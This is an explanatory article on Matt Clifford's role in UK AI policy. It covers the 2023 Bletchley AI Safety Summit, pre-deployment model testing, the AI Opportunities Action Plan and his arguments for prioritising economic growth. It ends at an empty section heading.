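# Matt Clifford: from the Bletchley AI Safety Summit to the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan

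## Who is Matt Clifford, and what did he say about AI risk in 2023?

Matt Clifford is a British technology investor who has advised both a Conservative and a Labour government on artificial intelligence. In 2023 he prepared the first international AI Safety Summit for the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. A year later he drew up the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy for economic growth, for Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models.

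In 2011 Clifford and Alice Bentinck founded Entrepreneur First, a start-up investor that picks promising individuals before they have a company, helps them find a co-founder, and invests in what they build. Between 2018 and 2022, according to his website, he also wrote a weekly newsletter on AI, geopolitics and the way societies organise science. In 2022 he became the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research and is loosely modelled on DARPA, the US military's research agency. He resigned in September 2026 over the Anthropic job, as Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

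His AI work for the government began in early 2023 and did not at first focus mainly on safety. He told Warnock (2023), in *UK government should have intervened in DeepMind, says EF's Matt Clifford*, that his brief was to work out which AI capabilities the UK should own rather than merely have access to. He doubted that the state should build a rival to OpenAI, but he suggested public investment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the market was supplying too little of it. His interest in British-owned AI, which runs through his later work, therefore predates his safety role.

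This led to a taskforce with £100 million of public money. The New Statesman noted that in April ministers had presented it more as a way to build models than as a safety project. By June Sunak was promising "cutting-edge safety research". Ian Hogarth, another technology investor, became its chair, and in November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Clifford's website credits him with leading the taskforce's design work. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) uses the milder phrase "helped design". By then he was vice-chair of the institute's advisory board.

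### The TalkTV interview

Clifford made his best-known remarks on AI risk on 5 June 2023, two months before he had any role in the summit. TalkTV, a British news channel, asked him about an open letter that AI researchers and company heads had signed days earlier. The letter ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reports his answers fairly fully. He separated near-term risks from long-term ones and called the near-term ones "actually pretty scary", because people could already use AI to devise bioweapon recipes or launch large cyber attacks. He thought the letter was instead about what happens after humans create an intelligence greater than their own, and he put a two-year timescale for that at the "bullish end of the spectrum". Asked for the chance that AI would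 wipe out humanity, he replied, "I think it is not zero." He said biological and cyber attacks could pose "very dangerous threats to humans that could kill many humans – not all humans", and that this followed "simply from where we would expect models to be in two years’ time".

The headlines merged claims that Clifford had kept separate, though *AI could become powerful enough to create weapons and 'kill many humans'* (McShane, 2023) did mention the weapons. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that society might have two years to save the world and that Clifford put the chance of human extinction at "zero", the opposite of his answer. He responded on Twitter that both short- and long-term risks "are real" and deserved hard and urgent thought, but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He also complained that the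 headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*.

That complaint is only partly fair. Clifford did say "kill many humans" and did say two years, but he was describing what models might enable a malicious person to do. He did not predict that anyone would do it.

### Ten weeks as sherpa

On 10 August 2023, the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* named Clifford and Jonathan Black, a former deputy national security adviser, as the Prime Minister's Representatives for the summit. They were its sherpas, the diplomatic term for officials who negotiate and prepare a summit on a leader's behalf. Black had done this job for the G7 and G20, but Clifford had not. Clifford took leave from his firm and worked on the summit for about ten weeks, then spent two more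 on the handover.

He later described those weeks to the podcaster Jordan Schneider in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*. He said he had arrived with a narrow idea of what Britain wanted on AI and what it could offer in return. But the companies he was negotiating with were also arguing with the government about its online safety bill, which some of them disliked, and other countries had to consider their whole relationship with the UK.

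The invitation to China was the contentious one. The government had decided early that talks on governing AI would lack credibility without China, but part of Sunak's own party disagreed. Clifford went to Beijing with colleagues and found that they were "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, his hosts talked about AI systems that copy and improve themselves, and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These concerns were close to those he knew from Western online forums on AI safety.

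His team designed the summit in two layers. The first was global, and he expected it to produce only a general statement that China and the United States could both sign. The second was for Western countries and their partners, and he wanted more substance from it, above all on security testing. When MPs asked whether China had balked at the testing agreement, Clifford answered that nobody had intended to include China. He said that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China, that Western ones had none inside it, and that the tests were too intrusive to discuss without long-standing security ties.

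Schneider suggested to Clifford that this had been the easy part, since a government can readily agree that a new technology matters. Clifford thought the criticism fair, but described the result as "small, but it's important". He said that in the autumn of 2023 China felt far behind and American export controls on chips seemed to be working, which made Beijing more willing to talk. By early 2024 Chinese confidence had recovered, and he was unsure that even the thin text would have been possible that May.

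### What the summit produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Clifford gave MPs his account of it on 8 November, two days before he left the job (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said the main achievement was getting AI safety onto the international agenda at all, and that in the summer he would probably have settled for that. He then listed four more concrete results.

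All 28 countries at the summit and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledging the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also recognised the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so the text included the growth argument from the start.

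The countries also agreed to a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Each government would nominate experts, mostly academics. Clifford compared the idea, with some hesitation, to the UN's climate panel. An MP asked whether such a slow process would leave the report immediately out of date. Clifford said the same worry had led the organisers to push for holding the next summit, where the report was due, after six months instead of 12. He added that, by luck, this would also be just before the next generation of models came out.

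He called the summit's agreement on pre-deployment testing a "landmark". Such testing examines a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. By his account, nine companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) had agreed to let governments, including their national security staff, test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks. The summit chair's statement (UK government, 2023) also refers to "state-led testing" before release.

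The agreement itself, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker and includes no promise by any company to hand over a model before release. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and accepted that developers have a responsibility to test their models. The governments acknowledged an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations happen. Clifford told the MP Dawn Butler that she would find an agreement on access in that statement, but this is hard to reconcile with its wording.

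He was franker about the Declaration's legal force, telling her it was "not a treaty" and saying of the companies, "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." Three leading developers had earlier promised AISI access to their models, but it was still negotiating the contracts. AISI had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because he thought testers needed a model only in the form the public would get.

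The last item on his list was two further summits, in South Korea and France. He said both hosts had accepted on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits.

### His case for concern

Clifford began his argument to the MPs with the amount of money going into AI models. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected OpenAI and its rivals to release models in 2024 with between 10 and 100 times that investment, which would mean $600 million to $6 billion each. He said he could not think of a similar moment in his 12 years of investing in new technology.

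He added that extra spending makes models more capable in general, but neither governments nor developers can predict what a particular model will be able to do in a field such as biology. By default, the companies would then make it available to almost anyone, including people who "wish us harm". Apart from misuse, he described what he called the more catastrophic risks, which arise as societies put more of their economic and social processes under the control of AI systems. In *Matt Clifford: What does the future of AI look like?*, a government question-and-answer page from the same week, he named misuse and loss of control as the two biggest dangers.

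Clifford argued against leaving the testing to developers, because they do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats and because competition would make it harder for them to test for long. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in testing GPT-4 for six months, but at the time it had no serious rival with a chatbot of that kind. It would have rivals by its next model, and every month of testing would keep the product from paying customers.

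The argument holds even if the new models turn out to be harmless, because its only conclusion is that someone outside the company should look at them before release. But its urgency rests almost entirely on the forecast about spending.

Katherine Fletcher, another MP on the committee, worried that safety rules would crush small firms. Clifford answered that the burden should fall only on the few companies that build the most powerful models, and that a small business using one of those models would benefit from knowing it was safe. People had often asked him why an investor would stress safety over innovation, and he replied that the "only AI that will be adopted is safe AI". He praised the government for not placing that burden on anyone else, and told the committee that outside general-purpose AI, regulators mostly needed more skills and staff, not more powers.

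He was also careful not to alarm the MPs. "This is not a doom and gloom story," he said, and he judged the risk from the models of the day "relatively low". He considered it an open question whether a model could help someone carry out a large cyber attack or plan a biological one, though in June he had said on television that people could already use AI for such things. He may have become more cautious after five months of working alongside the people testing the models, or he may have spoken less carefully in a live interview. He did not expect AI to match humans across all domains in 2024 or 2025, but he noted that serious people in the field thought it possible within the decade, and he wanted governments to prepare. A few months later, he told Schneider that he was not "a doomer on AI in the way that some people are", though he could not see how anyone could rule out change on the scale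 of the Reformation.

### How the forecasts fared

The forecast about spending was right in direction but probably too early. The Science and Media Museum's *How Britain can harness the AI revolution* describes a later public event where Clifford said that the computing power behind frontier models had grown a billion-fold since 2012 and that the world would spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Neither figure is the cost of a single model, and not all models released in 2024 cost ten times as much as GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

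His worry about commercial pressure looked sound within months. AISI announced in February 2024 that it had started pre-deployment testing, as Politico noted in *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024). But the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, soon relayed another Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given the institute access to models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The November 2023 text contains no promise of such access, so it is difficult to call this a broken promise. Later in 2024 AISI did test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, so the arrangement led to some testing, but more slowly and with fewer companies than Clifford had led MPs to expect.

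Bengio's panel had an interim report ready for the first follow-up summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Clifford had described the second, in Paris in February 2025, as a safety summit, but safety "took a backseat to innovation" there, as Computing's *IT Essentials* put it. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the closing declaration.

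By June 2025, two years after the TalkTV interview, no one had traced a mass killing to an AI model. But Clifford had been talking about what models would make possible, and he was close to right about that. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

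## What does the AI Opportunities Action Plan recommend, and how much of it concerns safety?

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, it asked Clifford for a plan for growth through AI. Peter Kyle, the new secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, announced the commission on 26 July. Under the terms of reference, set out in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), Clifford was to write a roadmap "to capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity". He had to consider how Britain could build a globally competitive AI industry, how businesses and public services could use AI, and what data, infrastructure, procurement and "regulatory reforms" this would require. Clifford, a technology investor, would report to Kyle. Officials would support him and help him deal with any conflicts of interest.

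The terms of reference do not contain the words "safety" or "risk." Kyle promised "the safe adoption of AI across the economy" when he told MPs about the commission (the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024)), but he seems to have thought Britain was already doing well on safety. When he published the finished plan, he said that "we have led the world on AI safety" and that the country now had a responsibility to lead in seizing the opportunities (the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025)).

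The plan is weak evidence that Clifford changed his mind after Bletchley, because Kyle had chosen the subject before Clifford began writing. It is still some evidence of his priorities, because the brief covered regulation and he could choose how much to say about frontier AI.

### Foundations, adoption and homegrown AI

Kyle published the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Of its 50 recommendations, 30 deal with the foundations of an AI economy and 19 with getting people to use the technology. The last one, on homegrown AI, is in its own section.

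The foundations start with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Clifford wanted the government to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers for researchers and start-ups, at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected a pound to buy eight times as much computing by then, so the cost would rise far less than twentyfold (about two and a half times if the government bought everything at the end). He also assumed that the need for compute would keep growing fourfold every year, or roughly a thousandfold over five years, so public researchers would fall further behind the companies at the frontier even after the expansion. Publicly controlled machines were to be the smallest part of the country's supply, with most of it coming from private data centres in Britain and agreements with friendly countries.

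To get the private data centres built, he proposed AI Growth Zones, where developers would get faster planning decisions and quicker access to clean power. He suggested putting them in former industrial towns with spare energy capacity, and named Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, as a possible pilot. Other recommendations in this part concern public datasets, visas, scholarships and a government headhunting team that would bring a few elite researchers to Britain.

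The second part is mostly about the public sector's own use of AI. Clifford thought public bodies already had good AI projects but kept them small and separate. He recommended an approach called "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials would first look for problems AI might solve, with an AI lead for each of the government's five "missions". They would then build or buy prototypes quickly, test them and publish the results. Whatever worked would get central funding to spread beyond the organisation that had tried it. His example was a £21 million NHS fund that had put AI diagnostic tools into 12 imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts.

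Recommendation 50, the most interventionist, calls for a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. Clifford modelled it on the Japanese and Singaporean agencies that steered industrial growth in the 1960s. The unit could invest in companies, set up joint ventures with them, and offer them compute, data and help with recruiting from abroad. In return, Britain would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI is governed. This recommendation does concern safety, because Clifford expected the people who own and run these systems to decide how safe to make them.

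### Where the £400 billion comes from

Clifford's case for adoption includes an estimate that AI "could grow the UK economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030". A footnote cites *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report that Google, which sells AI tools, commissioned from the British consultancy Public First. The plan's main text does not mention Google's connection with the estimate. Public First did say that Google had supplied no extra data and did not endorse the figures.

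Public First began with an American database of about 17,000 work tasks in some 800 occupations. It had a language model judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, added up the results using American employment and wages, and converted them to British occupations. Finally, it assumed, based on the history of earlier technologies, that the full economic effect would take 10 to 20 years.

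That last assumption is hard to reconcile with the date. Ten years from 2023 is 2033, so most or all of the range falls after 2030, and the published method does not specify how much of the gain should arrive early. The estimate also leaves out the effect on some jobs and businesses, as HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report* pointed out. The estimate is best read as a guess at how much working time AI might save if people adopt it widely.

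In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) used OECD estimates to suggest that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. That figure is the top of a range and happens to match the earlier total.

### Section 1.4 and recommendations 23 to 29

Nearly everything the Action Plan says about safety is in section 1.4, whose title refers to "safe and trusted AI development and adoption through regulation, safety and assurance". Clifford opened the section by praising Britain's "pro-innovation approach" as an advantage over countries with more rules. He wrote that the government had to protect people from the most significant risks "without blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". He did not say what those risks were, and the plan never mentions biological weapons or loss of control, which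 were central to his evidence to MPs in 2023.

In Recommendation 23, the important one for frontier AI, Clifford asked the government to keep supporting AISI and to expand its research on model testing, the basic science of safety and society's resilience. He noted that AISI was the first such institute to test frontier models before release. He also called it essential to act quickly "to provide clarity on how frontier models will be regulated", and wanted any regulation to protect the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built.

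Clifford assumed that some regulation was coming and asked ministers to say what it would be, but he did not ask for a law, compulsory testing or a power to stop a model's release. His request to preserve trust is ambiguous, because a law could give AISI a firm right to see models or damage the voluntary arrangements on which it depended, and he did not say which he expected.

The next five recommendations have little to do with dangerous models. In recommendation 24, Clifford wanted copyright rules on text and data mining (copying large amounts of material for computer analysis, including AI training) to be at least as competitive as the European Union's. Recommendation 25 would fund more AI expertise at regulators. Under recommendation 26, government departments would tell the regulators they sponsor to enable "safe AI innovation". Recommendation 27 supports regulatory sandboxes, in which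 companies can try out products such as drones and driverless cars under supervision.

Recommendation 28 would require every regulator to report each year how it had helped AI-driven innovation and growth, including how long it took to issue guidance and decide on licences. If that did not change regulators' behaviour, Clifford suggested that the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". The body could license trials of AI products, override sector rules and take on liability for anything that went wrong. He proposed starting with small pilots for specific applications.

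This goes well beyond what he told MPs in 2023, when he said that regulators mostly lacked skills and staff. The body would deal with products in fields such as medicine and transport, so this is not a proposal to loosen control of frontier models. Clifford had always wanted to put the burden on the few companies at the frontier and spare everyone else. In the plan, he worked out how to spare everyone else in much more detail than how to put the burden on those companies.

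Recommendation 29 is about assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as its seller claims. Clifford wanted the government to build assurance tools itself and to increase funding for new ones, partly through AISI's grants for safety research. Even here, the stated aim is "to increase trust and adoption".

### How many recommendations concern safety?

How many of the plan's 50 recommendations concern safety depends on how broadly safety is defined. Only two, numbers 23 and 29, meet a narrow definition, which requires that a recommendation would directly fund or organise work to find or reduce harm from AI systems.

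A broader count also includes recommendations that would help with safety or security as a side effect. This adds four, bringing the total to six: number 5, on data centre security; number 20, because the headhunters might recruit for AISI; number 25, because better-staffed regulators can spot more problems; and number 26, because it mentions safe innovation. It is hard to get much higher than six without counting things like data privacy.

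The press figure of two in 50 is therefore correct under the narrow rule. TechRepublic noticed "relatively few nods to AI safety" in the first part of the plan and gave the same two examples: support for AISI and assurance tools. But the figure counts all recommendations equally, although they differ greatly in scope. Number 23 covers all of Britain's testing of frontier models and the question of how to regulate them, while number 45 is about a website for sharing good practice.

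### The government's reply

The UK government published its reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), on the same day as the plan, with a foreword by Keir Starmer endorsing the plan. Ministers agreed to 47 recommendations and partly agreed to two. They responded to recommendation 24, on copyright, only by saying they had launched a consultation. The law firm Bird & Bird reported 48 agreements in *What is the impact of the new “AI Opportunities Action Plan” on UK AI regulation?*, presumably because it counted the consultation as agreement.

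Neither of the two partial agreements concerned safety. Recommendation 13 was for a copyright-cleared collection of British media that the state could license to AI developers abroad, and ministers agreed only to consider what part the government might play. Recommendation 21 concerned visas for graduates of leading AI universities, such as the Indian Institutes of Technology, and ministers replied that other visa routes were already open.

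Many of the government's agreements committed it to little. It often said only that it would "explore" or "scope" something, and it answered the advice to buy AI smartly by restating it, saying the department "will procure smartly from the AI ecosystem". It also softened recommendation 28 without saying so. Ministers would only "request" reports, and only from regulators with significant AI activities, and they did not mention the central body.

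On recommendation 23, however, ministers promised more than Clifford had asked for. Labour's 2024 manifesto had pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers now said they would consult on legislation to protect the country from the "critical risks" of the next generation of these models, and that they intended to make AISI a statutory body. They gave spring 2025 as the date for these commitments. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, observed that the plan itself did not discuss potential AI legislation in detail.

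### AISI got its money, but the law did not come

A month after the plan came out, Kyle replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. He said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Weapons and cyber attacks were what Clifford had warned about on television in 2023, so the change was less of a retreat from safety than the new name suggested.

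The institute also grew, as he had recommended. It received £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and by January 2026 it had over 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the plan's first year. The government set aside up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit and £2 billion for compute, so safety's share of these three sums was larger than its share of the plan's recommendations (two of 50).

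The progress report's section on regulation and safety contains nothing about the promised legislation for the most powerful models or about making AISI a statutory body.

Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister by July 2026, at first changed how the government organised its work on AI more than the policy itself. He set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, and moved responsibility for AISI there too. The Cabinet Office announced the changes in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The taskforce's remit was again growth and public services.

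In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government said this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then argued that Britain had in effect already banned it. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He added that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

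Narayan's defence was odd. Breese quoted a lawyer who thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train. Clifford's plan was also meant to remove the two obstacles Narayan relied on, too few data centres and restrictive copyright, and the government had accepted most of the plan. If it succeeds, Narayan's argument for doing without a law will no longer apply.

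In October, ministers proposed adding a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would come closer to compulsory testing than anything in the Action Plan.

But in November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. AISI's access to models remained voluntary, and the MPs pointed out that nothing guaranteed models would be tested before release, or that anyone would act if AISI and a company disagreed about a model's safety. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a release. Clifford had admitted the basic weakness to another committee three years earlier.

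By the end of 2026, Burnham was mainly pursuing international rules on AI. He planned to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to work towards a global code, and on 30 November he told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems (the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

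Almost two years after Clifford called it essential to act quickly, companies still do not know how Britain will regulate frontier models. The government has carried out the part of recommendation 23 that needed funding but has not decided how to regulate these models.

### What the government has delivered

In January 2026 the UK government said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. Regulation was one of the weaker areas, where the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counted only half of the recommendations as met. The idea of a body that could bypass sector regulators survived in some form, as ministers asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab", an economy-wide sandbox for products that existing rules hold back.

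| Recommendation | Official position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Twentyfold growth in public compute | 21 exaFLOPs, up from 2 in 2024; target of 420 by 2030 |
| AI Growth Zones | Five designated, with £28.2 billion of investment attributed to them |
| AI in public services | A third of NHS chest X-rays AI-assisted |
| UK Sovereign AI | Up to £500 million; main phase to begin in April 2026 |

The compute figures come from an infographic issued with the progress report, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations a second. Much of the tenfold rise came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that was already under way when Clifford delivered his plan. The target of 420 is twenty times the new figure, so nearly all of the expansion he asked for is still to come. The Growth Zones are also at an early stage. The government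 has chosen the sites and described the next task as moving "from designation to delivery".

Clifford assessed the plan in April 2026 on the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026), an episode of a podcast presented by Amol Rajan. Rajan introduced the plan as "enacted in full", which the government itself had not claimed. Clifford thought ministers had done the things within their direct control "pretty well", and he gave Starmer credit for backing the plan. He thought the hardest parts had been those that depended on planning and energy, especially the Growth Zones, which had moved more slowly than he would have liked.

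He blamed this on governments that will not upset people who object to building things, and cited the environmental report for Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, which he said ran to 44,000 pages. He did not blame incompetent officials, and said that two public bodies, AISI and ARIA, move as fast as the best start-ups he has invested in. The other obstacle was the price of electricity, which he said is higher in Britain than anywhere else in Europe, so an international investor with a frontier data centre to build can choose France instead.

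## What reasons has Clifford given for putting growth first?

Clifford has given his reasons in the Action Plan, in a speech in October 2025 and in several interviews in 2026. He gave the earliest in May 2024, halfway between the summit and the plan, in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), which announced a programme for start-up founders. He recommended an essay on def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration", by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

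Clifford wrote that "almost everything we value is downstream of scientific and technological progress". He also wrote that people who face a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences, such as vaccines and cyber security. After Bletchley he had asked himself what he could do about AI in the private sector, and he chose the second approach. He called defensive technology "close to a free lunch" because it helps whatever one thinks of regulation.

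This approach works best against misuse, since a vaccine protects people whether or not an AI model helped to design the virus. It is harder to imagine a start-up selling protection from a system that its own developers cannot control, though Clifford asked what technologies would make a world with billions of AI agents go well. The Action Plan includes little of this; the closest it comes is a request for research on society's resilience.

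### The asymmetric bet

Clifford's main argument for investing in AI is meant to hold whether or not AI progress slows. People in his field were discussing a slowdown around the time of his review for the plan, which ran from 22 July to 3 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025). Three weeks before the review began, a venture capital podcast released an interview with him titled *LLMs Are Reaching a Stage of Diminishing Returns* (2024), though the title may not be his own view.

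In the plan, which the UK government published in January 2025, he wrote that experts on balance expected rapid progress to continue. He thought the risks of investing and preparing too little were "much greater than the risks from the opposite", and he called this a "crucial asymmetric bet". It compares four outcomes:

| | Britain invests | Britain holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI progress slows** | Large benefits from using today's models, plus better infrastructure and skills | Britain saves money but misses those benefits |
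| **AI progress continues** | Britain has a stake in advanced AI and helps shape science, technology and work | People abroad make all those decisions |

Clifford described every outcome except the top right one, which follows from the others. If he is right about the top row, investing is better in both cases, so the choice doesn't depend on a forecast. If he is wrong, investing can still be the better choice. For example, if missing a real AI boom would cost Britain ten times as much as building for a boom that never comes, investing is better as long as the chance of continued progress is above one in 11.

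The top row is weakest for compute. On Clifford's own figures, computing was quickly getting cheaper, so if progress slowed, Britain would have bought a lot of early hardware it did not need and that was losing value fast. Trained people and good datasets would hold their value better.

The table has no outcome in which AI progress continues and ends in disaster. Clifford could defend this omission by saying that American and Chinese companies will create most of the danger whatever Britain does, so the danger would be the same in both columns and would not affect the choice. But he also wanted British companies at the frontier, arguing that they would give Britain influence over how safe AI is. If Britain had enough influence to make AI safer, it could probably speed up the race too.

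Browne (2026), a former defence secretary writing for the defence think tank RUSI, gives the best reply to Clifford's bet. He argues that no state would benefit from anyone developing a technology that nobody can control, because every state would lose its sovereignty. A British stake in advanced AI would then be worthless. Browne wants governments to agree to ban superintelligence, an option Clifford did not consider in the plan. Browne accepts that Britain could not impose a ban alone, so Clifford's bet might still be the best choice if the other powers refuse.

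### Influence over how AI is governed

Clifford's main safety-related argument for growth was about who controls AI. He argued in the plan that some people and countries will decide how AI systems behave and which values they follow, "including their approach to safety", and that these decisions will shape everyone's lives. He wanted Britain to be one of those countries, and thought it needed companies at the frontier to become one.

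Clifford's 2025 argument that the AI industry would bring Britain influence over safety reverses one he made in 2023. Days before the summit, he wrote on PoliticsHome that Britain's leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the top AI companies.

He has some first-hand evidence. He told the BBC in April 2026 that he had negotiated with both the Biden and Trump administrations and that Britain's lack of bargaining chips was a real problem. In 2024 he told ChinaTalk that British politicians took AI seriously much earlier because having Google DeepMind in London gave them access to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and his team.

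But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so that example supports hosting a frontier company more than owning one. Britain's clearest influence on AI safety, through the summit and AISI, also came without a British-owned frontier company. Clifford acknowledged part of this in the plan, calling AISI's success "a significant and growing source of international influence". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests that Britain could also use its G20 presidency to seek global limits on AI if the United States and China agree.

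A national champion can also make a government less willing to regulate. In late 2023 France, where Mistral is based, pushed for weaker EU rules on general-purpose models. This problem matters for Clifford's argument, because influence over safety is useful only if the government is willing to use it, but he does not discuss it in the plan.

When Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* (2026). He had made much the same point to the BBC in April, when he said he went into government partly because he did not want a few private American companies to determine everything.

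### Stagnation and the £15,000

Clifford made his broadest case for growth in October 2025, at an event in London's O2 Arena held by Looking for Growth, which campaigns for more building and faster economic growth. "We used to be the richest country in the world, due to British exceptionalism," he said, according to SE Londoner's *MPs and entrepreneurs spoke at O2 arena event*. He thought the country had "broken our relationship with history, risk and success".

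Much of the speech listed British discoveries and inventions, from the laws of gravity to computer science and the National Health Service. Pearce (2025) quoted this list at length in *A speech that makes you proud to be British*. In *Make Britain rich again*, Martin (2025) called the 14-minute speech "counter cultural" because Clifford told a young audience that decline was not inevitable. The passages journalists quoted contain nothing about the dangers of AI, which is unsurprising at a rally about growth.

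In the BBC interview six months later, he said that British workers had not had a pay rise for 18 or 19 years, and that if the economy had kept growing as it did before the 2008 financial crisis, the country would now produce £15,000 more per person each year. He put this at more than 30% of GDP per person. Fixing Britain's *Make Britain Rich Again*, an unsigned website that promotes his speech, gives £16,000 rather than £15,000.

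Clifford's figure of £15,000 is about right. British GDP per person was roughly £43,000 in 2025, so £15,000 is about 35% of it. To be 35% richer after 18 years, Britain would have had to grow about 1.7 percentage points a year faster than it did. Onward's *The Turnaround* describes GDP per person as almost no higher than in 2008 and average wages as no higher. Clifford's figure therefore implies that normal growth is about 2% a year, close to the average in the decades before the financial crisis.

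Clifford's figure assumes that Britain could have kept up its earlier growth while other rich countries slowed down. Resolution Foundation's *Ending Stagnation* put the cost of Britain's widening productivity gap with France, Germany and the United States at £3,400 per person, less than a quarter of Clifford's figure. When Amol Rajan pointed out that other countries had also stagnated, Clifford called it a bizarre attitude for a country that had built railways without waiting for anyone else. That is a fair answer to complacency, but the lower figure is a better guide to how much Britain could recover by copying those countries.

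Clifford wants growth because national wealth gives a country choices, such as spending more on the NHS, making the streets safer or giving people more leisure. He said that sharing existing wealth more equally would not be enough, and that hardly anyone today would want to live on an equal share of the national income of 1900. Few economists would dispute the link between growth and living standards. The Resolution Foundation's *Mountain climbing* (2026) says GDP per person "isn't everything" but "in the long run it is almost everything".

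It is less obvious that AI is the remedy. In their essay *Foundations*, Ben Southwood, Samuel Hughes and Sam Bowman blame the stagnation on the difficulty of building homes, transport and energy supply. They say Britain generates only two thirds as much electricity per person as France, and its tram lines cost two and a half times as much per mile. Clifford largely agrees. He told the BBC that Britain has excellent frontier industries but is failing at the middle layers, such as housing, infrastructure and energy. On this view, planning reform would raise growth even if AI disappointed, and AI would help less without that reform.

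He thinks nobody fixes this because the people who lose from a change are easy to identify and can go on television, while those who lose from the lack of change are scattered and do not know who they are. He said that Britain gives up any upside to protect itself from every downside. His argument is persuasive for housing, where a mistake means some people lose their view. It would be a poor rule for the dangers he described in 2023, because a country cannot make up for a pandemic with faster growth later. Clifford has not applied the argument to frontier models, but he has not said where it stops applying either.

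### AI sovereignty, tax and the concentration of wealth

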